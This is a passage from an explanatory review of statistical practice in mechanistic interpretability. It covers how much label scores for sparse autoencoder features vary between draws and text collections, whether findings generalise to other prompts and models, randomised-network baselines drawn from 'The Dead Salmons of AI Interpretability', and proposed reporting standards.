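The fourth, **purity**, measures whether the feature's strongest activations occur only on texts that express the labelled concept.

The study varied one choice at a time, using four text collections, five random draws of ten example texts, two models to write the labels, and three paraphrases of each label. It also compared three types of sparse autoencoder, since researchers often use these scores to decide which type is better. The table gives the percentage of the variance due to each source, first for Pythia and then for Apertus.

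| Score | Text collection | Draw of examples | Labelling model | Paraphrase | Autoencoder type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The type of autoencoder never accounts for more than 15%, and usually for 3% or less. The paper's main text gives different figures for a few entries, such as 59% instead of 50% for the effect of the draw on simulation scores in Pythia, but the conclusion is the same. The shares add up to about 100%, so they cover only the variation due to these five sources and leave out differences between features. They also depend on the options tested. For example, leaving out the collection of computer code would probably have reduced the share for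 text collections.

One Pythia feature received nearly the same label in all five draws, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The instability must therefore come mainly from the scoring, and checking that the labels agree would not reveal it.

An interval that accounts for only one source of variation can be misleadingly narrow. The mean simulation score over 239 Pythia features was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws. Treating the features as the sample gives an interval with a half-width of about 0.03 to 0.04 in each draw, and most of these intervals don't overlap. Treating the five draws as the sample gives a t interval from about −0.10 to 0.49. If each feature's examples had varied independently, the five means would have differed by only a few hundredths. Something common to all the features must also have changed between draws, and the variation attributed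 to drawing examples may include its effect.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws before interpreting a difference between autoencoders. Five draws for Pythia took about six hours. At least half of the variance in scores should come from stable differences between features, and the sets of top features should overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. Researchers should also report the text collection, how they selected the examples, the number of draws, the labelling model and at least one measure of stability. The study kept the scoring model and the layer fixed, so it did not test how much those affect the results. Van der Ben and colleagues also make no claim about whether stable scores would measure interpretability.

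More data can reduce the variation between random draws, but it cannot determine which text collection to use. Researchers have to state that choice or report a separate result for each collection.

### Other prompts and other models

An interval for one distribution of prompts guarantees nothing about another distribution, however large the sample. A researcher can extend it only by assuming a limit on how much the prompts change. Suppose the interval for a mean effect runs from 0.451 to 0.549, scores lie between −1 and 1, and at most 5% of future prompts will be of an unknown new kind. The mean could then be as low as 0.95 × 0.451 − 0.05, or 0.378, if the new prompts all scored −1, and as high as 0.572 if they all scored 1. Sampling more of the old prompts would narrow the original interval but would not reduce the uncertainty about the new ones.

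Evidence on whether findings carry over to new prompts is mixed. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits from paraphrased prompts shared most of their connections, but Wu and colleagues found groups of sentence templates whose circuits hardly overlapped. The ten features with the best simulation scores on one collection of general web text overlapped with the ten best on another no more than expected by chance.

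In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) included a change of setting in the study. Their language models could answer a question alone or give up points to consult an expert. In three models, the researchers patched activations between versions of the same question with different costs or wording, then repeated the tests with other costs, levels of expert accuracy and phrasing. After a correction for multiple comparisons, 18 of the 36 patching comparisons had significant effects in the predicted direction both when patching forwards and in reverse. For instance, patching at the position where the model responds reproduced the effect of describing a cost as a wait in all three models, while patching at the number that states the cost did not. Some of the other comparisons may have failed for lack of data and others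 because the effect was absent, so 18 out of 36 is not a replication rate.

Whether a finding carries over to other models depends on the kind of finding. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes comparing components by their function, their position in the network, when they develop during training, how they relate to other components, and their location in weight space. Trott tested this on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs of each of four sizes of Pythia. A single curve for all the models explained 95% of the variance in how strongly the best such head attended to the previous token during training. The heads typically emerged after about 1,000 training steps. Their position was less predictable. In the smallest model, they appeared in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

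Claims about when these heads appear therefore have better support than claims about where they appear. Trott measured the heads' attention patterns, not their contribution to the output, so the study doesn't show that they have the same function. Nine runs are also a small sample. Even if all nine contain such a head, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of runs that do starts at 66%. Models from different developers don't form a clear population to sample from, because companies choose their designs for their own reasons.

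### Whether to compare with zero

Many studies conclude that a component matters if the interval for its effect excludes zero. In a network where nearly everything is connected, few effects are exactly zero, so with enough prompts almost every interval will exclude zero. With a standard deviation of 0.25 and a million pairs, an effect of 0.001 is four standard errors from zero. A researcher who cares only about effects above 0.05 should instead check whether the whole interval is above 0.05.

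Zero can also be the wrong baseline because a network that has learned nothing relevant may still produce a positive result. For instance, a classifier trained on the activations of a random network can predict sentiment better than chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes running the same analysis on randomised networks.

Let T be a measure of how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher computes T for the trained network and for B randomised networks. The p-value is

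(1 + the number of randomised networks with T at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1).

If the trained network were another draw from the same random process, its value would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values, apart from ties. The probability of a p-value of 0.05 or less would then be at most 5%. This holds for any B, but B limits how small the p-value can be. With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.0099.

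Testing many components requires far more random networks. With 100 of them, no result can remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for more than five tests. Correcting for all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small would take about 650,000. Recording only the largest T in each network needs fewer random networks and gives one valid test of whether the trained network contains anything unusual.

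*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each.

Linear probes predicted sentiment from BERT's average activations on 1,000 film-review sentences. The probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing. Their advantage over probes on randomised networks grew in the later layers but was not significant at any layer.

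Probes on BERT identified the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, and only those layers were significantly better than the random networks. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is available from the words themselves.

**Place coordinates.** Probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random networks kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) but had random weights in the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing. This fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was about 25 standard deviations by the end.

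The place experiment is the most informative of the three because it separates what the embeddings contain from what the later layers add. Most of the apparent "map" was already in the embeddings, but training the later layers added to it. For sentiment, the result was not significant, and a confidence interval for the difference in accuracy would show how large the trained network's advantage could still be.

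The p-values also describe variation between random networks on a fixed set of sentences or places. A claim about new sentences requires resampling the sentences as well.

### What each randomised comparison rules out

The paper lists several ways to randomise a network or its data. They remove different things, so a significant result has a different meaning for each:

| Comparison | What it preserves | What a significant result rules out |
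|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and inputs | The architecture and the input words are enough to produce the result |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Also the embeddings | The embeddings alone account for the result |
| One block with new random weights | The rest of the network | The result doesn't depend on what that block learned |
| Random rotation of the activations | Distances and everything a linear probe can read | Arbitrary directions do as well as the network's own neurons |
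| Partly trained network | Architecture and earlier training | The result was equally strong before the later training |
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | The method finds an equally good pattern for any labels |

A random rotation is a useful comparison for neuron labels but a poor one for ordinary linear probes, because a probe refitted after the rotation reaches the same accuracy. A single partly trained network provides only one comparison, so it cannot produce a small p-value. None of these tests gives a reason to prefer one circuit over another that fits equally well.

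### Proposed reporting practice and its cost

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that a study report:

- the behaviour and inputs it explains, the questions the explanation should answer, the explanations it considered, and the error measure;
- the error of the best explanation, which shows whether any of the candidates is adequate;
- whether the evidence singles out one explanation, and the whole equivalence class if it doesn't;
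- a confidence set or another measure of uncertainty, including sensitivity to the choices of method;
- the result of at least one comparison with a randomised network or randomised data;
- whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open.

Researchers need not use formal notation for this, but they should be able to state each item if asked. Much of it takes little computation. Bootstrapping reuses stored activations, rotating them requires no new runs of the network, and 20 randomised networks are enough for a single test at the 5% level.

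Comparing a trained network with randomised ones takes much more compute for circuits, because a fair comparison repeats the entire search on every randomised network. An exact search in GPT-2 small takes 32.5 million runs, so adding 20 randomised networks raises the total to 682.5 million. A gradient approximation makes the comparison feasible, but its bias may differ between trained and random networks, so some exact runs are still necessary on both.

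### Objections to the practice

Some researchers would rather improve the methods than add statistics to them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the improvements so far, such as limiting the flexibility of probes and comparing them with random baselines, are statistical remedies that people introduced one case at a time. Recognising them as statistical would make them easier to apply consistently.

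The reply is only partly convincing. The second-order correction to attribution patching comes from calculus, and computing an interval around the uncorrected scores would not have produced it. But the correction doubled the error in one setting, which researchers found only by comparing it with exact patching. Better methods can reduce the errors that sampling theory ignores, but checking whether they have done so requires measurements on a proper sample.

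Some researchers judge an explanation by whether it helps with a practical task, such as predicting failures or changing a model's behaviour. The paper has the same aim but points out that a test of usefulness also needs a measure of uncertainty and a baseline, because an explanation from a random network might help just as much.

The paper excludes exploratory work from its proposal. Someone who looks through hundreds of neurons for an interesting pattern is generating hypotheses, and requiring an interval for each one would slow the search without making the eventual claim more reliable. The exemption ends when the researcher presents the pattern as a finding about the network, and the researcher should then test the pattern on new prompts.
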